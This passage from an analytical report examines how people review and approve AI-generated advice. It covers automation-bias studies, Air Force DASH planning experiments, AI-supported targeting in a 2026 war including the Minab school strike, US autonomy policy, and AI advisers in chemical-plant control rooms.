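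Measuring distrust requires knowing how often people kept a wrong answer after receiving right advice. That rate depends on how many first answers were wrong, which the published counts do not include. Suppose, for illustration, that cadets' first answers were right 80% of the time and civilians' 65%. Of every 100 rounds with right advice, cadets would have started with a wrong answer in 20 and switched to the right one in about 11, or just over half. Civilians would have started with a wrong answer in 35 and switched in about 10, or 28%.

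Under the same assumption, cadets who were right at first would have switched to wrong advice about 10% of the time, and civilians about 28%. The cadets would have separated good advice from bad fairly well, while the civilians would have been equally willing to follow either. With other starting accuracies, cadets could have been as willing as civilians to take good advice. The similar figures of 44.4% and 45.1% are consistent with either possibility.

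A related problem, which Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone who was wrong at first and ignored right advice may have been confident in the first answer instead of distrusting the algorithm. Ignoring the advice also did no harm on average, because the adviser was right half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than a coin. Participants didn't know this, but it means the experiment can't show how much people lose by ignoring a machine that is usually right.

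### How far the cadets' result carries over

Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but they were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for civilians, who did hardly better than chance. A person who can tell that an aircraft is friendly has less need to decide whether to trust the algorithm. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly, so the comparison probably still reflects some difference in skill.

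The samples differ in other ways too. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, though they accept that it explains some of the cadets' greater experience with AI. The civilians lived in nine countries, while the cadets were volunteers from one academy, and fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted took part.

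Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped the cadets. The cadets did know more about AI, but neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. The explanation has some support, because cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training (8.5% and 4.6%), while the young civilians switched about equally often for both (11.7% and 11.4%). It is sensible to consider how well a machine has been tested, although both kinds of adviser were right equally often in this experiment.

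The result applies least well to approving plans, which contain many claims to check instead of one. Participants also committed to an answer before seeing the advice. In the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, people who did this relied less on wrong advice than people who saw the advice first. Approvers nearly always see the machine's plan first, so they might follow the machine's mistakes more often than the 8.3% figure suggests.

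### Why people check a reliable machine less

The participants met an unfamiliar adviser ten times at most, whereas a grid operator may work with the same software for years. The stopping rule predicts that people should check a machine less as it becomes more reliable, and experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Similarly, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people who monitored an automated system while doing other tasks missed more of its failures when its reliability stayed the same than when it alternated between high and low.

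A short run of sound plans can be enough to make an operator stop checking. Suppose an operator initially believes that one plan in ten is flawed, and gives this belief as much weight as experience with ten plans. After seven sound plans, the operator's estimated risk is one in 17, or 5.9%. In the earlier example, checking was no longer worthwhile once the risk fell below 6%, so the operator stops.

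Once the operator stops checking plans, they learn about a flaw only if it causes visible trouble. Suppose 5% of the plans are flawed, but only one flawed plan in five visibly fails. Over the next 200 plans, the operator approves ten flawed ones and hears about two. Someone who counts the other 198 as sound will put the risk at about 1%, a fifth of the true figure. The operator's reasoning is sensible at each step, but the evidence now makes the machine look more reliable than it is.

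A good record can also persuade people to trust a machine with a task that the record doesn't cover. Hawley writes that Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 strengthened the Army's faith in it. In 2003, its crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But hitting missiles is a different task from telling them apart from friendly aircraft. Similarly, an operator whose software has handled a hundred routine overloads has little evidence about how it will handle a storm.

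### Why people miss rare faults more often

When faulty plans are rare, approvers can catch a smaller share of them even if they check every plan equally. Many faults are ambiguous. A load forecast may look a little low, or a refuelling time a little tight, and the approver has to decide how suspicious a plan must look before rejecting it. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, treats a person's ability to tell good from bad separately from the level of suspicion at which they act.

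Suppose each plan gives the approver a feeling of suspicion that can be expressed as a number. For good plans, the number varies around 0, and for bad plans around 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Passing a bad plan costs ten times as much as rejecting a good one. If a share *p* of the plans are bad, the approver keeps the total cost lowest by rejecting every plan whose number exceeds

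1 + ½ ln[(1 − *p*) / (10*p*)].

This threshold rises as bad plans become rarer. The table shows the results for an approver who applies the formula perfectly.

| Share of plans that are bad | Level of suspicion needed to reject | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Bad plans approved, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.15 | 98% | 56% | 8 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 85% | 17% | 15 |
| 1% | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 6 |

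The approver is equally good at telling good plans from bad in all three rows, but catches fewer than half of the bad plans when only one plan in a hundred is bad. When nearly all plans are sound, a slightly odd forecast is most likely harmless, so the approver needs stronger evidence to justify a rejection. An organisation that tested this approver with half of the plans deliberately faulty would measure a catch rate of 98%, far higher than the rate in normal work.

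Telling the approver in the bottom row to be more suspicious would raise the catch rate, but it would also stop more good plans. If the approver went back to rejecting everything above 0.95, the catch rate would be 85%, but the approver would reject 170 good plans in every 1,000 instead of 16. To catch more bad plans without rejecting more good ones, the approver needs better evidence or more skill at reading it.

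When faults are rare, people also have few chances to gain that skill. An operator could easily work for months without learning what a typical fault looks like. Planting faulty plans among the real ones is one way to provide more examples.

### Training and the loss of skill

People can also lose skills they once had. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on the officers who controlled Patriot's fire. Their training had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and according to the briefing, some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them "have atrophied". This is the Army's own diagnosis after the shootdowns, with no measurement of skills before and after, so it is fairly weak evidence of how much the officers had lost.

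The operators in the Tornado case were newly trained, so they could hardly have lost 12 years' worth of skill. More likely, the Army had stopped teaching it. The same can happen in an organisation that adopts planning software. The first approvers used to draw up plans themselves and remember where plans tend to go wrong. Their successors may only ever have approved plans, and may not have those memories to rely on when a plan looks slightly odd.

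Hawley describes how this happened with Patriot. Over about 25 years, its operators went from controlling the system by hand to supervising its automation, but their training and procedures did not change to match. Crews practised fixed drills and the Army judged them on their performance in them, so they could feel ready for combat without having practised deciding whether the computer was wrong. The British board similarly criticised training for concentrating on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

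Kahn and colleagues are hopeful about training, because their cadets made fewer errors than civilians. But in a 2010 review of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The cadets' results don't contradict this, because the cadets still followed some wrong advice and the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Practicing the task itself probably helps more than general warnings about automation. For a grid operator, that could mean regularly drawing up switching plans by hand, including plans for the unusual conditions in which the software is most likely to fail.

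## What happens when military commanders approve machine-made plans and targets?

In 2025, the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) compared the speed and quality of plans that staff drew up by hand with those that software produced for the same kinds of problem. The published results don't show how often people caught the machine's bad plans. In 2026, the United States used AI-supported targeting on a large scale in its war with Iran, and one of the sites it struck was a school.

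### Ten plans in eight seconds

For DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to write software that matches weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, a rate about 400 times as high.

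Some of the machine's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloudy weather. The weapon, aircraft and target could each be a sensible choice on its own, and a strike planner who checked the weapon's range and warhead but not the forecast would miss the fault.

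The official account is more favourable. Henley, writing for the Air Force's public affairs staff in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, because people's plans often fail too.

Henley also reports that, in one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. One defect therefore caused at least two-thirds of the invalid recommendations in that case. An approver who knows about such a defect can check every plan for it, but would otherwise probably miss it repeatedly.

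Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of each 300 would be invalid. No commander can read 300 plans, so the software or a staff member has to choose which ones the commander sees. That choice may affect the result as much as the final approval does.

### 97% against 48%

In DASH-3, held that September, American, Canadian and British operators worked on harder problems. Some were ordinary air strikes, but others involved a strange electromagnetic signal or a disabled ship. The table combines figures from both experiments. The DASH-3 figures are from Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

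| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan sequences of actions across air, sea, space and other domains |
| Staff | Three COAs in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, with 48% of COAs viable |
| Software | Ten COAs in about 8 seconds, not all viable | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's COAs viable |

The Air Force, which ran the experiment, also judged which plans were "viable and tactically valid". Its article doesn't define those words, give the number of plans the judges scored, or state whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Without the number of plans, readers can't work out how much of the gap might be due to chance, although a gap this wide probably isn't all chance.

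The figures also compare the best tool with typical human performance. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, says the organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people often forgot or misremembered what they read.

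The company behind the 97% figure had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them, so the result was partly due to the people who prepared the data. A wartime planning staff might not have time to repeat this work each time the situation changed. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating COAs is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out.

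DASH-3 hardly tested for the known fault in DASH-2, which involved weather, because the simulation could not fully include weather. People added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could score 97% in those conditions and still produce a plan that sent an infrared weapon into cloud.

Neither the Air Force's articles nor these press reports give a catch rate for either experiment. The Air Force may have the data to calculate one, since researchers recorded operators' performance and workload in DASH-2 and compared people working alone with people using the software.

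There are hints that operators corrected some plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the machine's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. She also said working with the tools increased her trust in them. Henley presents the operators' growing trust as progress. It is progress if they trusted the good plans more and still noticed the bad ones.

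### Could approval make good plans worse?

Human approval could lower the overall quality of plans if 97% of the machine's plans are sound and 48% of people's are. Suppose an approver reviews 1,000 of the machine's plans, with the 60% catch rate and 10% false rejection rate from the first example. The approver would reject 18 of the 30 bad plans and 97 of the 970 good ones.

The result depends on what replaces the 115 rejected plans. If staff write the replacements and 48% of those are sound, about 928 of the final 1,000 plans are sound, fewer than the 970 expected without approval. If the software writes the replacements as reliably as before, about 985 are sound. About 84% of the staff's replacements would have to be sound to match the 970 expected without approval.

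Experienced staff working on familiar problems would probably do much better than 48%. Counting sound plans also gives every failure the same weight, whether a missile misses an empty bunker or hits a hospital. An approver who mostly prevents failures like the hospital strike could be worth having even if more plans failed overall. A "tactically valid" plan can still be unlawful, and the DASH results don't show whether people or software were better at protecting civilians.

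### An assistant that drew attention away

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at the person using the machine. CAE, a company that makes simulators, ran the trial with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Participants protected a simulated site from intruders, attacks and other hazards by sending a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit or an emergency vehicle.

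The assistant used three language models. At the start, one wrote a plan for the whole scenario, which participants didn't see. A second used that plan to suggest the next step, usually within about ten seconds after the situation changed. A third answered questions. Participants carried out their own decisions and could ignore the advice.

Ten CAE employees with no military experience took part. Each did the task with and without the assistant, facing either five threats that came one after another or 14 that could overlap.

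| Number of threats | Investigated, without and with the assistant | Resolved, without and with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100%, 96% | 80%, 76% |
| 14 | 84%, 67% | 42%, 41% |

With 14 threats, people who had the assistant investigated about two fewer on average, a statistically significant drop. Having the assistant made no other significant difference. The share of threats resolved may have held steady because participants had only one unit of each type, which limited how many threats they could deal with, with or without the assistant.

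Eye tracking showed that people spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and less time watching the simulation and event messages, which may explain why they missed more threats. Approvers who spend time reading a recommendation have less time to observe the situation it concerns, so they may be less able to tell whether the recommendation fits.

The trial can't show how often participants caught bad suggestions, because Price and colleagues did not plant any or score the assistant's accuracy. They read its output afterwards and judged most of the advice credible, but they also found false statements. One participant asked whether more armed units were available, and the assistant said yes, although it had been told that there was only one. A participant who doubted that a plan was feasible and checked it with the assistant could therefore have become more confident in a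 plan that wouldn't work.

People with military training might have used the assistant better, and a more complicated task might have given them more reason to use it. The trial also used language models that companies have since replaced. Newer models would probably produce fewer false statements, but people would still need time to read the output.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known account of rushed approval in war concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system. Based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, the magazines +972 and Local Call reported in 2024 that Lavender had marked large numbers of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. According to the magazines' sources, the main check was often whether the person was a man.

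The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, which relies on the magazines' account, describes operators as under extreme pressure to strike quickly and unable to properly verify the lists they received.

The officers were anonymous and the army had a reputation to protect, so neither account settles how the reviews worked. A few officers' recollections also can't establish how long reviews took on average or how many wrong targets reviewers approved. Twenty seconds might be enough for a final look if other analysts had already examined the evidence properly, but reviewers could catch very little if that was the only human check. Confirming that a target is male can reveal when the machine has marked a woman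 by mistake, but not when it has marked the wrong man.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military has used AI more in this war than in any earlier one. The military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and passes possible targets to staff for review, work that used to require eight or nine separate systems.

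US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to officials quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. People familiar with the Pentagon's review said Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. General Michael Kurilla, who headed US Central Command until 2025, said the system built there could handle over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with room for more.

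A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken much longer if many teams worked at once or had examined the targets before the war. To judge the quality of the reviews, we would also need to know how many proposed targets the reviewers rejected, which Lyngaas and Zee News don't report.

Accounts of what AI contributed to the target lists differ. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets.

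Part of the disagreement may be about the word "target". In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) explains that the military has compiled lists of fixed sites over decades and uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Software could take a site that people listed years ago, rank it highly and recommend it for the first day of a war. Some people would say the machine had suggested the target, and others that it had only sorted a list.

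What an approver needs to check also depends on where the target came from. If software picked out a building from new images, the approver should ask whether it read them correctly, but if the building comes from an old list, whether the entry is still true.

People approved the strikes. A target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders before a crew fires a weapon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. On that description, the process was approval by consent, and several people could stop a strike.

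### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives a death toll of more than 150, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News, cited in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers.

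As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had not released its report on the strike. Officials said the report had been almost complete for several months, and sources told Bloomberg that the Pentagon intended to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest. The most formal statement about responsibility came on 19 May, when Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces. Nearly everything known about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

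Their accounts agree most on how the error began. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the military's main database still listed the site as a Guard facility. According to Futurism's summary of a March New York Times report, Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Two people with knowledge of the matter told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to a US strike, probably because of an intelligence error.

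The US military already had evidence that the site had changed. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises a September Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. By about 2017, walls separated the school from the military area, and images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the database used for targeting.

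Targeting officials reportedly used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the football field, so either the images were older or somebody failed to recognise what was in them.

None of these accounts blames AI for the false listing, but they differ on whether AI contributed in some other way. In March, officials told The New York Times that the strike was ultimately "human error", whatever the investigation found about software. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts, and he argues that AI would probably have caught the mistake if someone had used it to compare old and new images.

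The officials who spoke to Bloomberg, some of them involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. They said the site was entered into Maven with its outdated listing, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some people at Central Command had apparently expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

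If those officials are right, this was a form of automation bias in which people fail to act because a machine gives no warning. Wrongly expecting a warning can make a reviewer much too confident. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the sites on an old target list have become civilian. A reviewer who thinks the software would flag 90% of these should expect about one civilian site among every 1,000 unflagged ones. If the software can't detect such changes at all, there would be about ten.

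Other checks could have caught the error. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for a computer comparison of satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Officials told Bloomberg that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. The rules did not require a civilian-harm specialist to review the site, and the officials said none had.

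After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter said it had already found some anomalies. Software can evidently do part of this work, but there is no public information on how many outdated listings it misses.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It held that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman dismissed the finding and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Commanders have a duty to verify a target whatever tools they use, so the mission's conclusion doesn't depend on how much AI contributed.

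David Petraeus, a former CIA director, said in October that he believed a person had made the decision with AI's help, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. This was his opinion, not an inquiry's finding, but it fits what the officials have described. It also shows that a human decision proves little, since people approved this target with high confidence.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

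The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing, and senior officials must review certain kinds of autonomous weapon before the military develops or fields them. In May 2026, Lyngaas reported that the directive was still in effect.

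The directive does not define "appropriate". It sets no minimum time for reviewing a target, does not list the evidence a reviewer must see, and does not limit how many targets one person may approve in a day. A 20-second look and a two-hour investigation could both count as human judgment. The directive also does not require a person to approve every strike.

Leaving the term undefined lets the standard of review vary with the time available. A crew defending a ship against an incoming missile has seconds to respond, while a staff planning an attack on a building may have months, so a single rule would be too strict for the ship or too loose for the building. But the Pentagon could set different standards for different situations, and an undefined term gives a commander little help in deciding when a review has been too quick.

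The directive is also about weapons, while Maven is software that helps people choose where to aim them. A Tomahawk that flies to the coordinates it was given has worked as designed, even if a school is there. The weakness at Minab was in the information and the review, and changing the missile's design could not have corrected it.

The Pentagon says the human operator and the chain of command are responsible, whatever software they use. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to take feasible steps to limit civilian casualties, but it does not explicitly limit where in the targeting process they may use AI. Gary Corn, a former military lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. To answer, a commander would need to know something about where the information came from and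 how often the system is wrong.

### When speed is worth having

One argument for faster approval is that the enemy may not wait for a person to approve what its machines do. The Cipher Brief article argues that a side that does wait will always be slower than one that lets machines act on their own. Its clearest example is computer security, where an industry tracker measures the average time between the disclosure of a software weakness and the first observed attack on it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, so a defender who takes two days to approve a repair may be too late.

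Air defence has similar cases, such as the Patriot crew that had about a minute to respond to a supposed missile. Militaries already let some air-defence systems fire without a person approving each shot. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) notes that these systems work only within narrow limits that people set in advance.

Commanders have less reason to hurry when a target can't move. The school in Minab had been there for almost a decade. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg she thought a rush to hit pre-planned targets was harder to justify than a rush to hit moving ones, especially in an operation "launched by choice" and not in response to an attack.

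Commanders have a good reason to hit many targets at once in an opening strike, because the enemy could move its missiles and leaders if the attack came in stages. But the need for surprise is a weak reason to include every target on the list, since removing 50 doubtful sites from a list of 1,000 would still leave 950 to strike on the first day.

It is hard to know which 50 to remove. Personnel were confident that the Minab site was a military facility, so asking them for their least certain targets would probably not have saved the school. A rule based on the age of the evidence might have saved it. If the latest images of a site are seven years old, that is a reason to get newer ones, even if everyone is confident about the target.

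Fast planning could also leave more time for review. The DASH-2 staff took 16 minutes to write three plans. In that time, they could have spent 96 seconds checking each of the machine's ten plans. But an organisation can instead use the saved time to strike sooner or strike more targets. Officials told Bloomberg that the rush to prepare the opening attack on Iran had shortened the time for evaluating targets.

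Speed can increase the number of mistakes even if each strike is more accurate. If AI halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but allows four times as many strikes, the number of wrong targets hit doubles. Albergotti warns that, although people may be less precise, automation could in the worst case "make deadly errors at scale". Whether the extra strikes are worthwhile depends partly on whether they shorten the war or spare civilians elsewhere, which an accuracy rate doesn't measure.

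### What would count as meaningful human control?

People who want more than a signature from the approver often call for "meaningful human control". There is no agreed test for it, and people disagree partly about what a reviewer could realistically do. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

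The Cipher Brief article argues that reviewers who redo the machine's work lose much of the speed that was the reason for using it, but that there is little purpose in having reviewers who don't. The author thinks reviewers can still catch obvious errors but can't verify the machine's reasoning at the speed of an operation. A review that has become a formality is then worse than either a full review or none, because it delays the decision without making it safer.

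A reviewer can often test a conclusion without repeating the work behind it, which makes the dilemma less severe than it looks. A search of public listings could have shown that children attended a school in Minab, without anyone going through all the data in Maven. A quick independent check can catch some of the worst errors, but it will miss others, such as a person wrongly identified as a militant from intercepted calls.

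The approver also needs enough skill to understand what they are approving. The Cipher Brief article compares AI review with a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government computer systems and American "digital escorts" entered the changes for them. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand the changes. A junior officer with no experience of electronic warfare could be in the same position when approving a plan that involves it.

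Even a reviewer with enough time and skill has to answer questions that verification doesn't settle. Summers describes a British practice in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful attack on an enemy commander might still anger an ally or turn a local community against the forces it has been helping. Summers accepts that the current form of oversight can't keep up with machines, and wants allied governments to agree, before they finish integrating AI into targeting, on which judgments should remain human.

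His proposal would slow some decisions, and governments might disagree about which ones. The Cipher Brief article leaves more room for autonomy. It proposes either slowing or narrowing the system until people can review its output properly, or admitting that the machine is in effect making the decision and designing safeguards for that. In the second case, more of the responsibility would fall on those who built the system, tested it and authorised its use, since the person at the screen has little chance to change the outcome.

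## What happens when control-room operators approve machine advice?

An operator in a chemical plant can't postpone a reaction the way a commander can usually postpone a strike on a building. Temperatures and pressures keep changing while the operator decides whether to follow the software's advice. Control rooms are fairly easy to simulate, so researchers have been able to time and test what operators do.

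### Alarms that arrive faster than people can read them

One fault can set off dozens of alarms. If a pump stops, for example, a flow, a tank level and a pressure fall in turn, and each crosses its own alarm limit. The operator has to find the alarm that points to the cause while others keep arriving.

Two documents set the usual limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. Under EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in steady operation, and up to ten alarms are manageable in the first ten minutes after a major upset. ISA-18.2, the American standard, defines more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood and recommends that a plant spend less than about 1% of its time in one.

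Real alarm floods can be far worse. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion there in 1994. That is an average of one every 2.4 seconds. If an operator needs 30 seconds to read an alarm, find the equipment and decide whether it matters, even 20 alarms take up ten minutes and leave no time to check a recommended procedure.

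Advice also goes out of date while the operator checks it. Suppose the pressure in a storage tank is safe above 101,200 pascals and critical below 96,800, and a fault makes it fall by 400 pascals a minute. Once the pressure leaves the safe range, the operator has 11 minutes to stop the fall before it becomes critical. If checking the advice takes four minutes, seven remain, and the recommended adjustment may no longer be large enough.

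### A simulated formaldehyde plant

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI adviser in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 48 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. All could consult written procedures on a screen, and 25 also had the adviser.

The adviser first looks for readings that contradict each other. For example, if the automatic control is on but too little nitrogen is flowing into the methanol tank, it infers that something has failed. It then predicts the state of the plant for each of the next ten minutes and compares the possible actions by the likely cost of their consequences. It puts the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million.

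For the nitrogen fault, this calculation recommends switching to manual control and setting a flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by trial and error in the simulator, picks an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value falls outside the recommended range, the operator sees only the range. The operator also sees the suspected fault and its possible consequences. The operator then carries out the steps by hand or ignores them. On the ten-level scale of automation, this is about level 4, where the computer recommends one option.

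Each participant dealt with three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control failed and the operator had to set the nitrogen flow. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the power of a pump in the meantime. The third was a cooling problem that only a worker in the plant could repair. Until the repair, the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating during an alarm flood.

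### Faster, but not clearly safer

The table gives the average time from the start of the fault to the first control action, for 21 people in each group.

| Fault | Without the adviser | With the adviser | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | Yes |
| Reactor cooling, with alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | No (p = 0.14) |

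People with the adviser acted much sooner on the two simpler faults. Some of that gain probably came from earlier warning, because the adviser could detect a fault before any alarm sounded, while the written procedures were organised by alarm. To separate the effect of the early warning from that of the recommended action, the researchers would need a third group that received only the warning.

A follow-up paper, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), compares all four groups of 23 in the wider experiment, using data from 87 of the 92 participants. The first group had unranked alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms ranked by importance and paper procedures, the third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had ranked alarms, on-screen procedures and the adviser.

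Adding the adviser led to faster recovery and fewer alarms in the two simpler scenarios. But it did not significantly change how many people failed in any of the three. In the alarm flood, where failure meant letting the reactor get too hot, the p-value was 0.176.

Ranking the alarms did significantly reduce failures in the flood (p = 0.034). The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the researchers made about 30 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would probably be significant by chance. There may also have been fewer failures left for the adviser to prevent, since its users already had ranked alarms. Still, this simple change to the alarm list worked at least as well as anything else the researchers tried when the operators were busiest.

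One result for the flood may count against the adviser. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report an average "response time" of 680 seconds with the adviser and 788 without it. A higher figure is better here because, as Amazu and colleagues explain in the later paper, the measure in the third scenario, unlike the others, is how long operators kept control of the cooling, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but it gives no reason to think that the adviser helped.

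Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using such a system mainly when operators lack the time to follow the normal procedures. That seems sensible for a single urgent fault, but operators are also short of time in a flood, where the adviser helped least. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) found that the accuracy of people with the adviser fell during the flood and their reported workload rose. They may have been too busy to follow its suggestions precisely.

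Newer advisers that answer questions in ordinary language may have a similar weakness. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chat assistant or a dashboard of charts. The assistant reduced mental workload overall and saved time on easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as tasks became more complex, and neither tool was consistently more accurate. Participants also did not prefer to rely on the assistant alone for later decisions. They were managers studying fixed data, so the results may not apply to a live process.

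### Less effort or less attention?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) claim in their abstract that the adviser reduced workload. But on a standard questionnaire with six scales, from mental demand to frustration, only frustration was significantly lower. The overall score did not differ significantly.

*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) later analysed body measurements from 41 participants, adjusting for each person's readings at the start of the experiment. Participants with the adviser had smaller pupils during alarms, about 3.3 millimetres compared with 3.5 to 3.6 (p = 0.0029). Heart rate, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly.

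Pupils widen with mental effort, so the researchers took the smaller pupils as a sign that the work was easier. But the pupils could also have been smaller because people were thinking less about the plant, or because the extra panel made the screen brighter.

The researchers measured situation awareness, or how well people understood what was happening, in two ways. In a questionnaire after each scenario, people with and without the adviser rated their own awareness about equally. But on questions asked during the scenario, people with the adviser scored significantly lower. They did worse on questions about monitoring the plant and about their intervention, but not significantly worse on planning. If those scores are right, operators with the adviser may not notice that they understand less.

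Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest over-reliance as a possible cause, and eye tracking gives this some support. Abbas and colleagues found that, during the critical alarm in the second scenario, people with the adviser looked mostly at its suggestions rather than at the written procedures. (The abstract of that paper mentions increased awareness, but its results show a decrease.)

Over-reliance doesn't explain other results in the same paper so well. People who stayed closer to the adviser's suggested values tended to score higher on the live questions, whereas over-reliance alone should have left them understanding the least. More capable participants may have done both well. People who had more alarms also tended to score higher, perhaps because trouble made them look around the plant. The adviser's users had fewer alarms in the simpler scenarios, so part of the drop could come from having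 had less to notice.

### What people did with the advice

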